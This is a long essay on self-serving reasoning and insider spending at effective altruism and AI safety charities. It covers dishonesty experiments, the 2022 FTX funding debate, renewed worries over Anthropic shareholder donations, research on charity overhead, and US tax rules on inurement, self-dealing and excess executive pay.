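The selfish choice in these experiments benefited only the person who made it. An insider who approves a better office also helps colleagues and perhaps the mission, which ought to make the choice easier to justify. *Cheating more when the spoils are split* (Wiltermuth, 2011) reports four experiments in which people exaggerated their performance on a paid task more often when they would share the extra money with someone else, even a stranger, than when they would keep it all. In three of the experiments, sharing the money also made the exaggeration seem less wrong to them.

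Weisel and Shalvi (2015) asked pairs of people to roll dice in private and paid them when both reported the same number. Honest pairs would match about 17 percent of the time. Pairs reported matches about 80 percent of the time when both members gained equally, and less often when only one stood to gain.

This is the closest experimental evidence to a charity worker's position. However, the participants must have known when they were misreporting a number, so the experiments measure lying rather than sincere self-serving reasoning. The participants also shared the gain with another participant rather than with a cause. Dishonesty research calls for particular caution because journals have retracted several well-known papers over fabricated or unreliable data, including a 2012 paper reporting that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top. None of the experiments described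 here come from the retracted papers.

### Whether effective altruists are especially exposed

Some people in effective altruism worry that its organizations are unusually prone to self-serving reasoning. Much of the movement's work, including AI safety, gets little clear feedback, so people can easily build a reasonable case for what benefits them. The movement's habit of estimating cost-effectiveness can add to the problem, because these estimates often multiply many uncertain numbers. If an analyst multiplies ten numbers and makes each one only 10 percent too generous, the result is about 2.6 times what it should be. A reviewer who checked the numbers one at a time would find each one reasonable.

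People who pride themselves on careful reasoning may not be less biased. Hutmacher and colleagues describe some studies in which people with better scientific reasoning showed less bias, and others in which people used their abilities to defend what they already thought.

A group can also arrive at a biased view without any biased members. Suppose 100 careful people estimate the value of a proposed AI safety organization whose true value would roughly equal its cost. Through honest error, half of them overrate it and half underrate it. Those who overrate it are more likely to work there, fund it and write about it. The others go elsewhere, and few publish their reasons. A newcomer who reads everything available will find mostly favorable arguments, all of them sincere. The same thing can happen with pay, since people who think high salaries harm the mission are less likely to join a charity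 that offers them, so fewer of them are there to object.

abrahamrowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, describes this pressure from the inside. While abrahamrowe was preparing to start a small charity, people in the movement kept suggesting well-paid, influential work in San Francisco instead. It would be "a glorious coincidence," the post remarks, if the most enjoyable and prestigious option also did the most good. When abrahamrowe imagined the same jobs at the old salary, or without the closeness to power, they lost all their appeal. This is one person's introspection, but anyone who suspects that a benefit is affecting their judgment can try the same exercise.

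Some evidence points the other way. Lightcone closed a core program because it might have done harm, and an organization that could justify anything would have kept it open. People in the movement also listen to criticism. Readers of its online forum gave abrahamrowe's post a score of more than 400, although approving of a general warning may be easier than giving up a perk.

Outsiders could test for the bias by redoing organizations' estimates of their own impact. Careless errors should go in both directions, so if the new estimates were nearly always lower, something must have pushed the originals up. That could be self-interest, but it could also be the way funders choose projects. They pick projects with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high by luck. Those will tend to fall when anyone checks them, even if the people who made them had nothing to gain.

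### Whether incentives count against an argument

abrahamrowe's post set off an exchange about whether it is fair to bring up people's incentives at all. Nick Laing, who lives in Uganda and works in global health, complained that people on the forum gave no weight to conflicts of interest, even when someone had a huge amount to gain. They told each other to argue only about the claim itself. Laing's main example was Anthropic's decision to replace a safety plan that had clear limits with one that Laing considered vague and nearly useless. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife co-founded Anthropic, had defended the change with arguments that Laing found less compelling than Karnofsky's usual ones. Laing still wanted people to debate the claim, but to give somewhat less weight to the opinions of those with money or power at stake.

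Ben West replied that convincing examples of AI money corrupting people were hard to find. To West, the people usually cited seemed to have wanted profit, or held unusual views, from the start. Caleb P. answered that intelligent people in the movement who became corrupt would seem thoughtful and have reasons that were hard to dismiss quickly. West might therefore be asking for evidence that would be scarce even if corruption were common. West thought this gave too much attention to one possible explanation. People who regretted helping AI companies build more capable systems had most often told West that they had known they disagreed with their company's leaders but thought leaving would be even worse.

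Caleb P.'s point follows from Kunda's theory, which predicts that people who reason toward a conclusion they want will have reasonable-looking arguments for it. But if bad arguments are a sign of corruption and good ones don't rule it out, nothing a person says can clear them. Caleb P. said that none of this showed anyone was corrupt. West's explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because "leaving would be even worse" may have been true but is also the kind of belief that lets someone keep a well-paid job.

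Self-serving reasoning is hard to identify because people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. Someone who thinks a safety-minded company can make AI less dangerous has a good reason to join one, and acquires valuable shares afterwards. If that person later defends the company, an observer can't tell whether the shares or the original belief is responsible. Researchers can partly separate the effects of beliefs and wishes in experiments. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, and only some of them knew its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased their judgments. Researchers have no such test for one person's decision to stay at a company.

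The charge of self-serving reasoning also applies to almost everyone else in the debate, so dismissing people's opinions just because they have an incentive would leave hardly any to consider. AI companies profit if they believe their products are safe enough to sell. Critics of effective altruism can gain readers and standing by exposing its failings, and people who work on other causes compete with AI safety for some of the same donations.

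An incentive to reach a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false. In Messick and Sentis's experiment, the participants who stood to gain gave almost exactly the answer that would make hourly pay equal. Another commenter on abrahamrowe's post argued that it is better to debate the merits of specific projects, which seems right when people can examine those merits for themselves.

### When it is reasonable to discount a judgment

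Donors often can't examine the merits of an expense and have to rely on someone else's opinion. A director might recommend a new office 95 percent of the time if it were worthwhile and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. A donor who starts out 50 percent confident that the office is worthwhile should be only 54 percent confident after hearing the director recommend it. A reviewer with nothing to gain might recommend 80 percent of worthwhile offices and 20 percent of the others. That reviewer's recommendation should raise the donor's confidence from 50 to 80 percent.

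These invented figures show why discounting an opinion is different from believing the opposite. The director's recommendation is still very slight evidence in favor of the office, so a donor would be wrong to treat it as proof of waste. If the director said that the office was not worth the money, the donor should be 80 percent confident that it wasn't, because a director who wants the office would rarely say that if it were worth the money. An insider who argues against their own interest can be as informative as an independent reviewer.

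An argument that outsiders can check doesn't need to be discounted because the person making it benefits. Anyone can confirm the rent, or the calculation showing that a 5 percent gain would cover the extra cost. A list of such arguments still calls for some caution, since an insider may have collected ten good reasons for the office without looking for the reasons against it.

A claim deserves a larger discount when the person making it has more to gain and when the evidence is vaguer. The same rule should apply to critics. A director's guess about how much more productive the staff would be in a new office deserves a heavy discount. The director's complaint about noise in the old office deserves a much smaller one, because a donor can visit and check.

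## The argument that a vital mission justifies spending on staff

A donor who discounts a director's opinion of a new office can still examine the reasons for renting it. At AI safety organizations, the reasons for spending on staff often take this form:

1. Preventing a catastrophe from AI is worth an enormous amount.
2. The work of the organization's staff helps to prevent one.
3. Money spent on their comfort, pay or location produces more of this work, or better work.
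4. Therefore, the spending is justified.

People can believe all three premises sincerely and with good reason, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show at most that the spending does some good, and the same money might do more good if spent another way.

### The three premises

The first premise can hold even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. Effective altruists often estimate that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so saving as many people that way would cost about $40 million. Counting people not yet born would make the figure much larger.

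But nobody can measure a change of one in a million. An analyst could as easily have written one in a billion, which would make the project worth $40,000, and a project that backfires has negative value. Defenders can reply that being hard to measure doesn't make a danger smaller, and that ignoring it would also be a guess. That seems right, but it only supports the importance of the mission. Someone can agree that preventing extinction matters more than anything else without knowing how much one charity contributes to it, let alone one hour of a researcher's time.

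The second premise seems obvious, since charities that do research and policy work achieve things mostly through their staff thinking, writing and talking to each other. But some hours achieve much more than others, and a few do harm, as Lightcone feared one of its programs had. The extra hours a perk provides may be worth less than average if, for example, a researcher who gets back from lunch 20 minutes early spends the time on email. They may be worth more if the time goes to the difficult thinking that email usually crowds out. Nobody tracks how the extra time is used, so the value of a typical hour is a poor guide to the value of an extra one.

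The third premise is most convincing for pay, because AI companies want to hire the same researchers. Abrahamrowe, who worries about what money does to the movement, had a rule of paying people enough to save for retirement and raise a family, but conceded that it "collapses" when a charity has to compete with the market.

Extreme frugality can also make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism, has described the first office that the Centre for Effective Altruism rented, in 2013. About a dozen people worked in a badly lit room in an estate agent's basement, on starting salaries of £15,000, and ate cheap baguettes and hummus every day. Few people will live like that for long, and those with children or no savings may never apply.

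However, generous pay attracts some people for the wrong reasons. James Özden, a grantmaker who replied to abrahamrowe, was glad that the movement could afford to attract great people, but feared that high salaries would dilute their commitment to the mission and make their decisions worse. This risk matters more in AI safety than in fields where managers can easily check results. But low pay is a crude test of commitment and favors people with rich parents, and charities can look for commitment in other ways when they hire.

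### A $30 lunch

Suppose a charity has a $30 lunch delivered to a researcher, who would otherwise lose 20 minutes by going out. If the researcher's time is worth $500 an hour, the 20 minutes are worth $167 and the charity gains $137. At $70 an hour, the 20 minutes are worth $23 and the charity loses $7. The lunch breaks even at $90 an hour.

An hour of staff time might cost the charity $70 in wages and benefits, while the staff might think it is worth $500 to the mission. Insiders can make a case for either figure, and given the stakes, they could defend $5,000. The person who picks the figure is often one of those who eat the lunch it justifies. The lunch can win approval without anyone being dishonest, because no measurement could show that $500 is too high. Kunda's theory predicts self-serving reasoning in this situation, since people accept the conclusion they want when they can build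 a respectable case for it.

The figure matters much less if the charity considers what else $30 could buy. At $70 an hour, it could buy about 26 minutes of another worker's time. If the two workers are equally good, that is more than the 20 extra minutes of work the charity gets by buying the lunch.

A more important mission doesn't strengthen the case for the lunch. Let *V* be the value to the mission of one hour of work. The lunch produces 20/60 of an hour, worth 0.33*V*, and paying another worker produces 30/70 of an hour, worth 0.43*V*. The second amount is larger whether *V* is $70 or $70 million, because *V* multiplies both. The numbered argument therefore needs another premise, that no other use of the money would do more for the mission. High stakes don't make that premise more likely to be true, but they make being wrong about it more harmful, since the wasted money could have paid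 for equally vital work.

The comparison sometimes favors the staff. The researchers in the earlier office example cost $200,000 a year each, or about $100 an hour. At that rate, $30 pays for only 18 minutes of a researcher's time, so the lunch is narrowly worth its price. A donor can check the $100 figure against the payroll, unlike the $500 figure, which came from the staff's opinion of their own importance.

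A charity should also compare the $30 lunch with a cheaper one, because an insider who compares it only with going out won't notice how little time the extra money saves. If a $12 sandwich delivered to the office saves 18 minutes, the other $18 saves only two more, at a rate of $540 an hour. The expensive lunch then isn't worth buying even if the researcher's time is worth $500 an hour.

### Whether good staff can be bought by the hour

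Defenders of the lunch can reasonably reply that nobody can buy just 26 minutes of an excellent researcher's time. Hiring takes months and uses up managers' time, and the new person may be worse than the existing staff. If an hour of the new hire's time is worth less than 78 percent of an hour of the current researcher's, the lunch is the better use of the money. The reply is strongest when the skills are very rare. If only a few dozen people in the world can do a job, a charity may have no better way to get more of it done than to make their days easier.

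The argument is weaker for recurring spending. Lunch at $30 for 20 people on 230 working days costs $138,000 a year, almost enough to employ another person full-time at $70 an hour. A charity that can't find anyone to hire could ask its funder for that much less, and the funder could give the money to another group.

The shortage may be smaller than insiders think. Denkenberger, a commenter on abrahamrowe's post, estimated that each job in the movement attracts between 30 and 300 applicants, and that probably thousands of well-qualified people have failed to get one. Those applicants may not be as good as current staff, and employers may have had sound reasons for rejecting them. But a charity that justifies a perk by a shortage of candidates should be able to say how many people it tried to hire, what it offered them, and why it rejected the other applicants.

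*utilistrutil's quick takes* criticized an EA Global conference in San Francisco, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, as too lavish. The wine never ran out, staff walked around collecting empty cups, and piles of free sweaters were left at the end. Eli, one of the organizers, replied that the events produced enormous value. One organization had valued the connections it made at them at $1.25 million or more, and someone had reportedly said they would give up $5 million in donations for the contacts they made at an event in Boston. Eli saw this as a reason to spend more if it led to more connections.

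Those figures came from people who had attended the events and didn't have to spend $5 million themselves. They are also estimates of the value of the whole conference. To justify the wine, an organizer would need to know how many connections people would have missed without it. utilistrutil was satisfied with Eli's reply but asked how many of the attendees would have met anyway, for instance online. Eli had no firm data but was very confident that it was less than half. That answer helps to justify holding a conference, but it is little help in deciding how lavish the conference should be.

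### What research on overhead adds

Insiders who want to spend more on staff can also point to research on overhead, a charity's spending on administration and fundraising. Donors often judge charities by their overhead ratio, overhead divided by total spending. If a charity spends $150,000 of its $1 million budget on its executives, accountants and fundraisers, its ratio is 15 percent. A donor can learn from this ratio what kinds of things the charity buys, but not whether the other $850,000 helped anyone.

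Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy tested why donors dislike overhead in an experiment published in *Science* in 2014. Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, an excerpt from a book by Uri Gneezy, describes the design. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 people who had given to similar causes, asking them to help pay for a $20,000 program. It randomly divided them into four groups of 10,000. One group got a plain request. The other three were told that a private donor had already given $10,000, and each was told a different use for it: as a first contribution to the program, to match new donations, or to cover all the overhead so that every new dollar would go to the program.

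The offer to cover overhead raised the most money, mainly because more people gave. According to KPBS's *San Diego Study Shows How To Double Charitable Giving*, it brought in $23,120, compared with $12,210 for the matching offer. The private donor gave the same amount in each case, so the foundation was equally efficient in every group. People seem to dislike paying for overhead themselves, even when they have no reason to think it wasteful. Gneezy compares this to the annoyance of donating $1,000 and then walking past the charity's chief executive in first class.

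Insiders can therefore fairly say that an outsider's discomfort is weak evidence of waste. But the experiment didn't test whether the overhead was useful, so it doesn't justify any expense. The fundraising result may also be unreliable. *Is “overhead” a tainted word?* (Qu and Levine Daniel, 2020) cites a later experiment in which people were not always more likely to give when another donor covered the overhead.

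Qu and Levine Daniel's own experiment shows how easily an explanation can persuade donors. They asked 1,482 people which of two disaster charities they would give $100. When both charities spent 5 percent on overhead, 72 percent chose the one that provided emergency relief. When that charity's overhead was 26 percent, only 39 percent chose it. This rose to 48 percent when the description added that the overhead was "to build long-term organizational capacity," and to 55 percent when it also left out the word "overhead." Participants saw no evidence that the charity was building capacity. The explanation could help a charity that really was doing so, but a charity that had wasted the money could have used the same phrase.

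Research on charities that spend too little gives better support for spending on staff. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes how funders expect unrealistically low overhead, so charities cut necessities and underreport their overhead. The false reports make the funders' expectations look reasonable, and the next round of charities has to meet them. At four youth charities in the study, reported overhead ranged from 13 to 22 percent, while true overhead ranged from 17 to 35 percent. A finance chief at one of them said that a similar charity counted 70 percent of its finance director's time as program work. The article also describes charities with broken computers and untrained staff, and one with furniture in such bad condition that movers refused to carry it.

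Gregory and Howard were consultants who advised nonprofits on management, so they stood to gain if nonprofits spent more on it, but tax records support part of their account. In *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, Lecy and Searing (2014) analyzed US filings from 1985 to 2007. After adjusting for charities' size and field, they found that the average reported overhead ratio fell by about 2.5 percentage points over the period. Most of the cuts fell on ordinary staff's wages and on professional fees. Spending on executives' salaries rose, so pressure to keep overhead low evidently didn't stop the people with the most influence from being paid more.

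Charities can also spend too much on overhead. In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, a 2022 article that shares its main title with Gregory and Howard's, Altamimi and Liu studied US arts and culture charities between 2008 and 2018. Higher overhead went with better results up to a point, and with worse results beyond it. Even if the same is true of AI safety groups, they would struggle to find the best level of overhead because they have no good measure of their results.

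None of this research bears directly on most of the disputed spending, because researchers' salaries, desks and flights usually count as program spending rather than overhead. Suppose a research charity spends $5 million a year, of which $500,000, or 10 percent, is overhead. If it then spends $300,000 taking its researchers to a beach resort and records the trip as research planning, its total spending rises to $5.3 million and its overhead ratio falls to 9.4 percent. A new charity that spends $400,000 of its first $1 million on lawyers, an accounting system and secure computers has a ratio of 40 percent. A donor comparing overhead ratios would choose the first charity, even though the new one may need everything it bought.

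A very high ratio can still be a useful warning. Lecy and Searing mention the Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two-thirds of its budget on fundraising and paid the founder's relatives 13 times as much as it spent on programs. But a donor can't conclude from a low ratio that insiders aren't benefiting, and the ratio's defenders and critics are mostly arguing about a different kind of expense.

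### The 2022 debate over FTX money

The high-stakes argument had the most influence in early 2022, when effective altruism suddenly had much more money. Sam Bankman-Fried, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and said he would give nearly all of it to good causes. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. Student groups began offering free dinners, flights and retreats.

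In April 2022, George Rosenfeld wrote on the movement's online forum that most of this spending was probably worthwhile but looked wasteful and self-serving, even to some committed members. They wondered whether sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend could be the most effective use of money. Critics soon asked similar questions about Wytham Abbey.

Rosenfeld also worried that the money could distort people's judgment, because a first-year student who can get paid work, free travel and good company by accepting the movement's ideas has little incentive to look for flaws in them. Rosenfeld had met student organizers who weren't convinced by longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, but pursued the funding anyway.

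Perks create a serious problem for the high-stakes argument, which depends on the premise that the mission is enormously important. People who enjoy the perks become worse judges of whether that premise is true, because they would have to give up the perks if they came to doubt it.

One reader responded that frugality could look bad too. After joining the movement, this person was surprised that it hesitated to pay for things that seemed clearly worth the cost, as if its members didn't quite believe what they said about the stakes. To this reader, a willingness to spend would have been more convincing.

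MacAskill joined the debate in May and called for "judicious ambition." He acknowledged that the movement might be fooling itself about the need to spend more, but thought it was more likely to fail by doing too little. People criticize a charity that wastes money, but hardly anyone blames a person for not founding a charity that ought to exist. In one of his examples, a group that spends $200 to send someone to an introductory retreat breaks even if the retreat has a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring that person to donate $100 million.

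Almost any expense could pass such a test, because nobody can tell a chance of one in 500,000 from one in 50 million. MacAskill recognized part of this problem and added that a group should spend less than $200 if a smaller amount would have the same effect. The reasoning is sound with that condition, but whether an expense is justified then depends mostly on whether a cheaper option would work as well.

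MacAskill also said that someone who lives on rice and beans and gives away much of their income is probably serious about doing good, and that it is harder to tell with someone who flies business class, though they may be just as serious. He praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The cheap car was no evidence of what was happening to customers' money, and it may have made people less suspicious, as the research linking moral licensing to reputation would suggest.

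Ben Kuhn thought the greatest danger was that easy money attracts people who don't care about the mission. The others had missed this, he thought, and worried instead about well-meaning people who reasoned badly. In large companies, he argued, managers who want only to advance tend to rise faster than those who are also trying to do a good job, and they protect themselves by controlling what their superiors hear. A movement that did nothing to prevent this could end up consisting almost entirely of such people.

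There were signs that such people had arrived. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a December 2025 post by a forum member called jenn, quotes an April 2022 warning by another member, CitizenTen. CitizenTen had seen people boast online that they could get grants by pretending to care about the right things, and had heard of chat groups devoted to gaming the applications. These stories are secondhand, and Kuhn had few firm examples either. Kuhn's critics pointed out that most applicants still got nothing. MacAskill said the Future Fund had rejected more than 95 percent of applications in its open call.

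One of Kuhn's readers doubted that grifters were a separate kind of person. The reader said that hardly anyone thinks of themselves as a grifter, and that nearly everyone is somewhat biased toward whatever brings them money and power. If so, an organization that screens out cynics when it hires still needs someone to question how its sincere staff spend money.

### The debate returns with Anthropic money

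FTX collapsed and the money disappeared before the movement had settled any of this. jenn reopened the debate because staff at Anthropic, many of whom knew the movement well, might soon be able to sell their shares and donate the proceeds. jenn also thought the old habits had never gone away, and quoted a 2024 essay by Ozy, who favored paying charity workers well but objected to glamorous spending. Ozy's main concern was that people who think saving the world should involve yachts may be in it for the status, and the price of a yacht mattered less.

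One commenter on jenn's post worried less about students taking free trips than about charities becoming afraid to offend their new donors. A group funded by people with AI company shares might stop arguing for a pause in AI development, or never start. The commenter suggested that charities disclose how much of their money comes from such donors and limit the share they accept. Another commenter thought the discussion was premature, because the money might never come, and billionaires who wanted to give would probably manage it themselves.

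Anthropic went public in November 2026, which answers part of that objection. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, so nobody yet knows how much will reach AI safety groups. In a February 2026 post described in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving had already said he expected more press attention and advised organizations to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrived.

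The mood of early 2026 reminded abrahamrowe of 2022. About six months before FTX collapsed, abrahamrowe had drafted but never published a post warning that standards were slipping. Back then, abrahamrowe wrote, almost anyone who used the right vocabulary could get a grant. In the new post, abrahamrowe said that Anthropic was a legitimate company and that nothing suggested another fraud, but complained that the movement, which used to support people in making hard choices, now tempted them to make easy ones.

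Some replies questioned whether anything was wrong. One commenter thought the most charitable explanation was that people simply disagreed with abrahamrowe about what would do the most good. Denkenberger pointed out that the Future Fund had paid only for work on the long-term future, so charities working on poverty and animal welfare were still short of money in 2022. abrahamrowe agreed that the post had generalized too much.

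Michael Townsend, who had promoted donations to global health charities before working on AI, shared the unease but didn't know what to do about it. One way to avoid being corrupted by money and power is to move to a field that has neither, but people who do that may accomplish less. Townsend found it hard to say how valuable a grant would have to be to justify high salaries and secrecy.

Marcus Abramovitch answered that extravagance can be worth paying for, but that people should count it as a cost. Abramovitch thought AI safety groups tended to solve problems with higher salaries, nicer offices and fancier events when they could have been more creative or worked longer hours. Abramovitch also thought they spent money because they had it and treated the amount they moved as a measure of success.

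Özden's example of spending that made people uneasy was a $2,000 coffee table, though people can often fairly justify such purchases on productivity grounds. The comparison used for the lunch also applies here. If a $300 table would do, the other $1,700 would pay for about 24 hours of work at $70 an hour, and it is hard to see how a nicer table could save that much time.

Tighter control over money can also go too far. In *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum member who works with major donors advised charities not to pitch to Anthropic staff individually, since most of the staff would rather give through a fund they trust. abrahamrowe replied that sending everything through a few like-minded funds would mean much less grift but also fewer experiments, and would leave a few dozen people in charge. The Future Fund had let many outsiders recommend grants, and abrahamrowe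 thought the new ideas this produced were worth some waste.

The same post quotes Özden, who took a job at a foundation and found that people then listened more attentively, agreed more often and even laughed more at Özden's jokes. Someone in that position will find it harder to learn that an expense is a bad idea. Abramovitch advised people with power to explain their decisions to someone smart whom they trusted before they had power and who gains nothing by agreeing with them.

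## What the law forbids when a charity benefits its insiders

Donors who pay for research can rarely tell how good it is, or even whether their money went into it. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist because of this problem. Someone who pays for famine relief abroad, for example, isn't there when the food arrives, so a for-profit company could deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. The non-distribution constraint, which stops a nonprofit from paying out its surplus to those who control it, removes much of the reason to cheat. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, calls this the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

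Insiders who can't take a charity's money as cash can still benefit from it in other ways. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, list free meals, better offices, shorter workdays and longer vacations. They think the ban on taking cash still protects donors, because a dollar of perks is worth less to an insider than a dollar of income (*δ* dollars in their model, where *δ* is less than 1). Cutting corners also hurts the insider, either by damaging their reputation or because they care about the work.

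Suppose the person running an organization could save $100,000 by doing shoddy work, but the damage to their reputation and conscience would feel like losing $80,000. A company's owner would do the shoddy work, because they would gain the full $100,000 in cash. A charity's director would gain only perks. If *δ* is 0.6, those perks would be worth $60,000 to the director, who would do the work properly. But if *δ* is 0.9, they would be worth $90,000, and the director would do the shoddy work. The constraint therefore protects donors least when insiders highly value what the charity can buy for them. For people whose friends and work are in the same place, a pleasant office or a retreat with colleagues may be worth nearly its full price.

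The model also predicts that donations improve a nonprofit's work, because an insider who already has good perks gains less from adding to them. This is encouraging for a field that expects a lot of new money, although in the model some of each donation still goes to perks. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) disputes the whole approach. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies, and it objects to comparing how much the managers of each would gain by cheating, since even a smaller gain rewards cheating.

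### Inurement, private benefit and self-dealing

Several overlapping rules in US tax law restrict how a charity may benefit its insiders. The strictest forbids private inurement, the improper passing of a charity's income or assets to insiders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regards any amount of inurement as grounds for revoking a charity's tax exemption.

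The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) explains that the rule still lets founders, officers and donors receive reasonable pay for their work and a fair price for what they sell to the charity. The test is whether the people in control protected the charity's interests and dealt with insiders as they would with strangers. A deal can fail this test even if the charity makes money on it, just as a director's reasoning about an office can be self-serving even if the office turns out to be worth the rent.

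The guide describes a law school run by members of one family. The school gave its officers interest-free loans and paid for their travel, entertainment and health spa memberships. The officers defended some of this as reasonable pay, but a court upheld the loss of the school's tax exemption. The school regained it in 1993, after giving unrelated trustees a majority on the board, letting an independent board control the family's pay, and barring trustees from voting on their own pay. In another case, a court accepted many loans to insiders because the insiders paid commercial interest rates and put up adequate collateral.

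A second rule limits private benefit, which can go to anyone, including people with no influence over the charity. The IRS tolerates it if it is a necessary by-product of serving the public and small compared with the public's gain. One organization that preserved a lake used for public recreation qualified for exemption even though its work helped the owners of lakefront property, because nobody could have preserved the lake without helping them. Another organization didn't qualify. It planted trees and picked up litter on a single city block, and limited its membership to people who lived, worked or owned property there. AI safety research requires desks and salaries, so the ordinary benefits of working at a research charity easily pass this test.

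Private foundations, which get their money from a few sources, face a stricter rule against self-dealing. It covers most transactions between a foundation and its insiders, even when the foundation gets full value. A founder who rents offices to a foundation for $250,000 a year when the market rent is $500,000 saves the foundation money, but still owes a tax of 10 percent of the market rent, or $50,000. The IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing* lists a further tax of 200 percent if the founder doesn't undo the deal. Reasonable pay is an exception, so a foundation can still employ its founder.

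Before 1969, US law allowed a foundation to deal with its insiders if the terms resembled those between strangers. Critics called that test subjective and its enforcement inconsistent, so Congress replaced it with a near-total ban. Other charities, known as public charities, may still deal with insiders at fair value. They can therefore accept a bargain from an insider, but someone has to judge whether the terms are fair.

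### What happens when a salary is too high

For decades, the IRS could penalize inurement at a public charity only by revoking the charity's tax exemption. Revocation was too harsh for most cases, and it punished the charity while the insider kept the money. In 1996, Congress added a tax on excess benefit transactions, in which a charity gives an insider more than it gets in return.

Suppose a charity pays an executive $450,000 a year for work worth $300,000, an excess benefit of $150,000. Under the rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, the executive owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, or $37,500, and must also repay the $150,000 with interest. If they don't repay it in time, they owe another 200 percent, or $300,000. Board members and officers who knowingly approved the salary owe 10 percent, or $15,000, between them. Their combined tax can't exceed $20,000 for any one transaction,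 so it stops rising once the excess reaches $200,000.

These taxes would do little to stop an executive who cared only about money. An executive who is caught and repays the excess loses $37,500, ignoring interest and legal fees, while one who isn't caught gains $150,000. On average, the executive comes out ahead unless the IRS catches more than 80 percent of such cases. The IRS does catch some cases; for example, according to the law firm Modrall (2016), an IRS project on executive pay that began in 2004 had led to more than $20 million in proposed or assessed taxes against 40 people by March 2007, an average of about $500,000 each.

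The rules treat an executive's sincere mistake more strictly than a board member's. An executive who honestly believes that $450,000 is fair still owes the 25 percent tax, though the IRS may cancel it if the executive had reasonable cause and repays the money. Board members owe nothing unless they knew the relevant facts and realized that the salary might be excessive. The IRS's *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a manual for its examiners, says that having reason to know is not enough. A board that admires its director too much to ask questions is therefore unlikely to owe the tax.

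The tax applies only when the person who benefits has substantial influence over the charity, or had it in the past five years. Board members and chief executives always count, as do their close relatives and their siblings' spouses. Founders and large donors often count too. A researcher who takes no part in management may not count, even with a very high salary. The tax also exempts fixed payments under a person's first contract with the charity if they had no such influence before signing it, presumably because an outsider has to bargain for the job. A charity could recruit a director from an AI company at a very high fixed salary without risking this tax, but a later raise would fall under the normal rules.

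Perks can break the rules even when an executive's total pay is reasonable. Suppose the executive whose work is worth $300,000 receives a salary of $250,000, and the charity also pays for $40,000 of personal travel. The total is $10,000 less than the work is worth. But if neither the charity nor the executive recorded the travel as pay at the time, the whole $40,000 normally counts as an excess benefit. This rule makes it harder to claim, after someone complains, that a perk was part of the salary.

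The charity itself owes a separate tax when it pays certain employees more than $1 million a year. The tax is 21 percent of the amount above $1 million, so a salary of $1.5 million would cost the charity an extra $105,000. The tax applies even if the salary is reasonable.

### How a board can protect a salary

If a board follows three steps in advance to set a salary, the IRS must presume that the salary is reasonable. The IRS can overcome that presumption only with enough evidence to discredit the comparisons the board relied on. A board that skips the steps hasn't broken the law, and the IRS can't treat the omission as a sign that the salary is excessive.

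1. People without a conflict of interest approve the salary before the charity pays it. The executive may answer their questions but must leave before they debate and vote. The executive's relatives and subordinates can't take part, and neither can anyone whose own pay the executive approves.
2. Before deciding, they obtain data on what comparable people earn. This can include surveys, pay for similar jobs at similar organizations, and written offers the executive has received from similar institutions.
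3. They record the terms, who was present, who voted, what data they used and how they got it. They must do this within 60 days or by their next meeting, whichever is later. If they approve a salary outside the range in the data, they must explain why.

These steps would prevent some of the problems that the psychology experiments found, because the executive doesn't decide what is fair and the board has to look at evidence before voting. But the list of conflicts covers family, employment and money, not friendship. Two people can't approve benefits for each other, but a board member who once shared a house with the director, has worked in the same movement for ten years and admires the director can still vote on the director's salary. In a field as closely connected as AI safety, a board could satisfy the first step even if every member would find it easy to say yes.

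### Which salaries count as comparable

In the worked example, the executive's work was worth $300,000, but in practice a board has to infer that value from what other people earn. The law defines reasonable pay as what "like enterprises (whether taxable or tax-exempt)" would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. An AI safety charity can therefore compare its pay with that of companies as well as other charities.

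Suppose a charity wants to pay its research director $450,000, when similar research charities pay $250,000 and AI companies pay $900,000. These figures are invented, but the gap is real. If the charities are the right comparison, the director receives an excess of $200,000 and owes an initial tax of $50,000, even though the salary is half of what the companies pay. The board might sincerely regard either comparison as the natural one, much as the two sides in the teachers' pay negotiations did when choosing comparable school districts. A board that follows all three steps still gets to choose its comparison, and the presumption then protects that choice.

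A charity that takes in less than $1 million a year has even more room to choose, because it needs pay data from only three comparable organizations in similar communities. A new AI safety group in San Francisco might find three nearby that pay well.

The IRS doesn't have to accept the comparison. Under its guide, examiners should consider a person's duties, hours, training and experience, and the size of the organization. An examiner could object that a charity with 20 staff isn't similar to a company with billions in revenue, or that the charity's research director spends half the week raising money. But the examiner would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the two jobs are alike.

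A board can't set pay by the importance of the mission. The legal standard is what employers ordinarily pay for the work, so staff who think an hour of their time is worth $5,000 to humanity can't use that figure to justify their pay, even if the argument might persuade donors.

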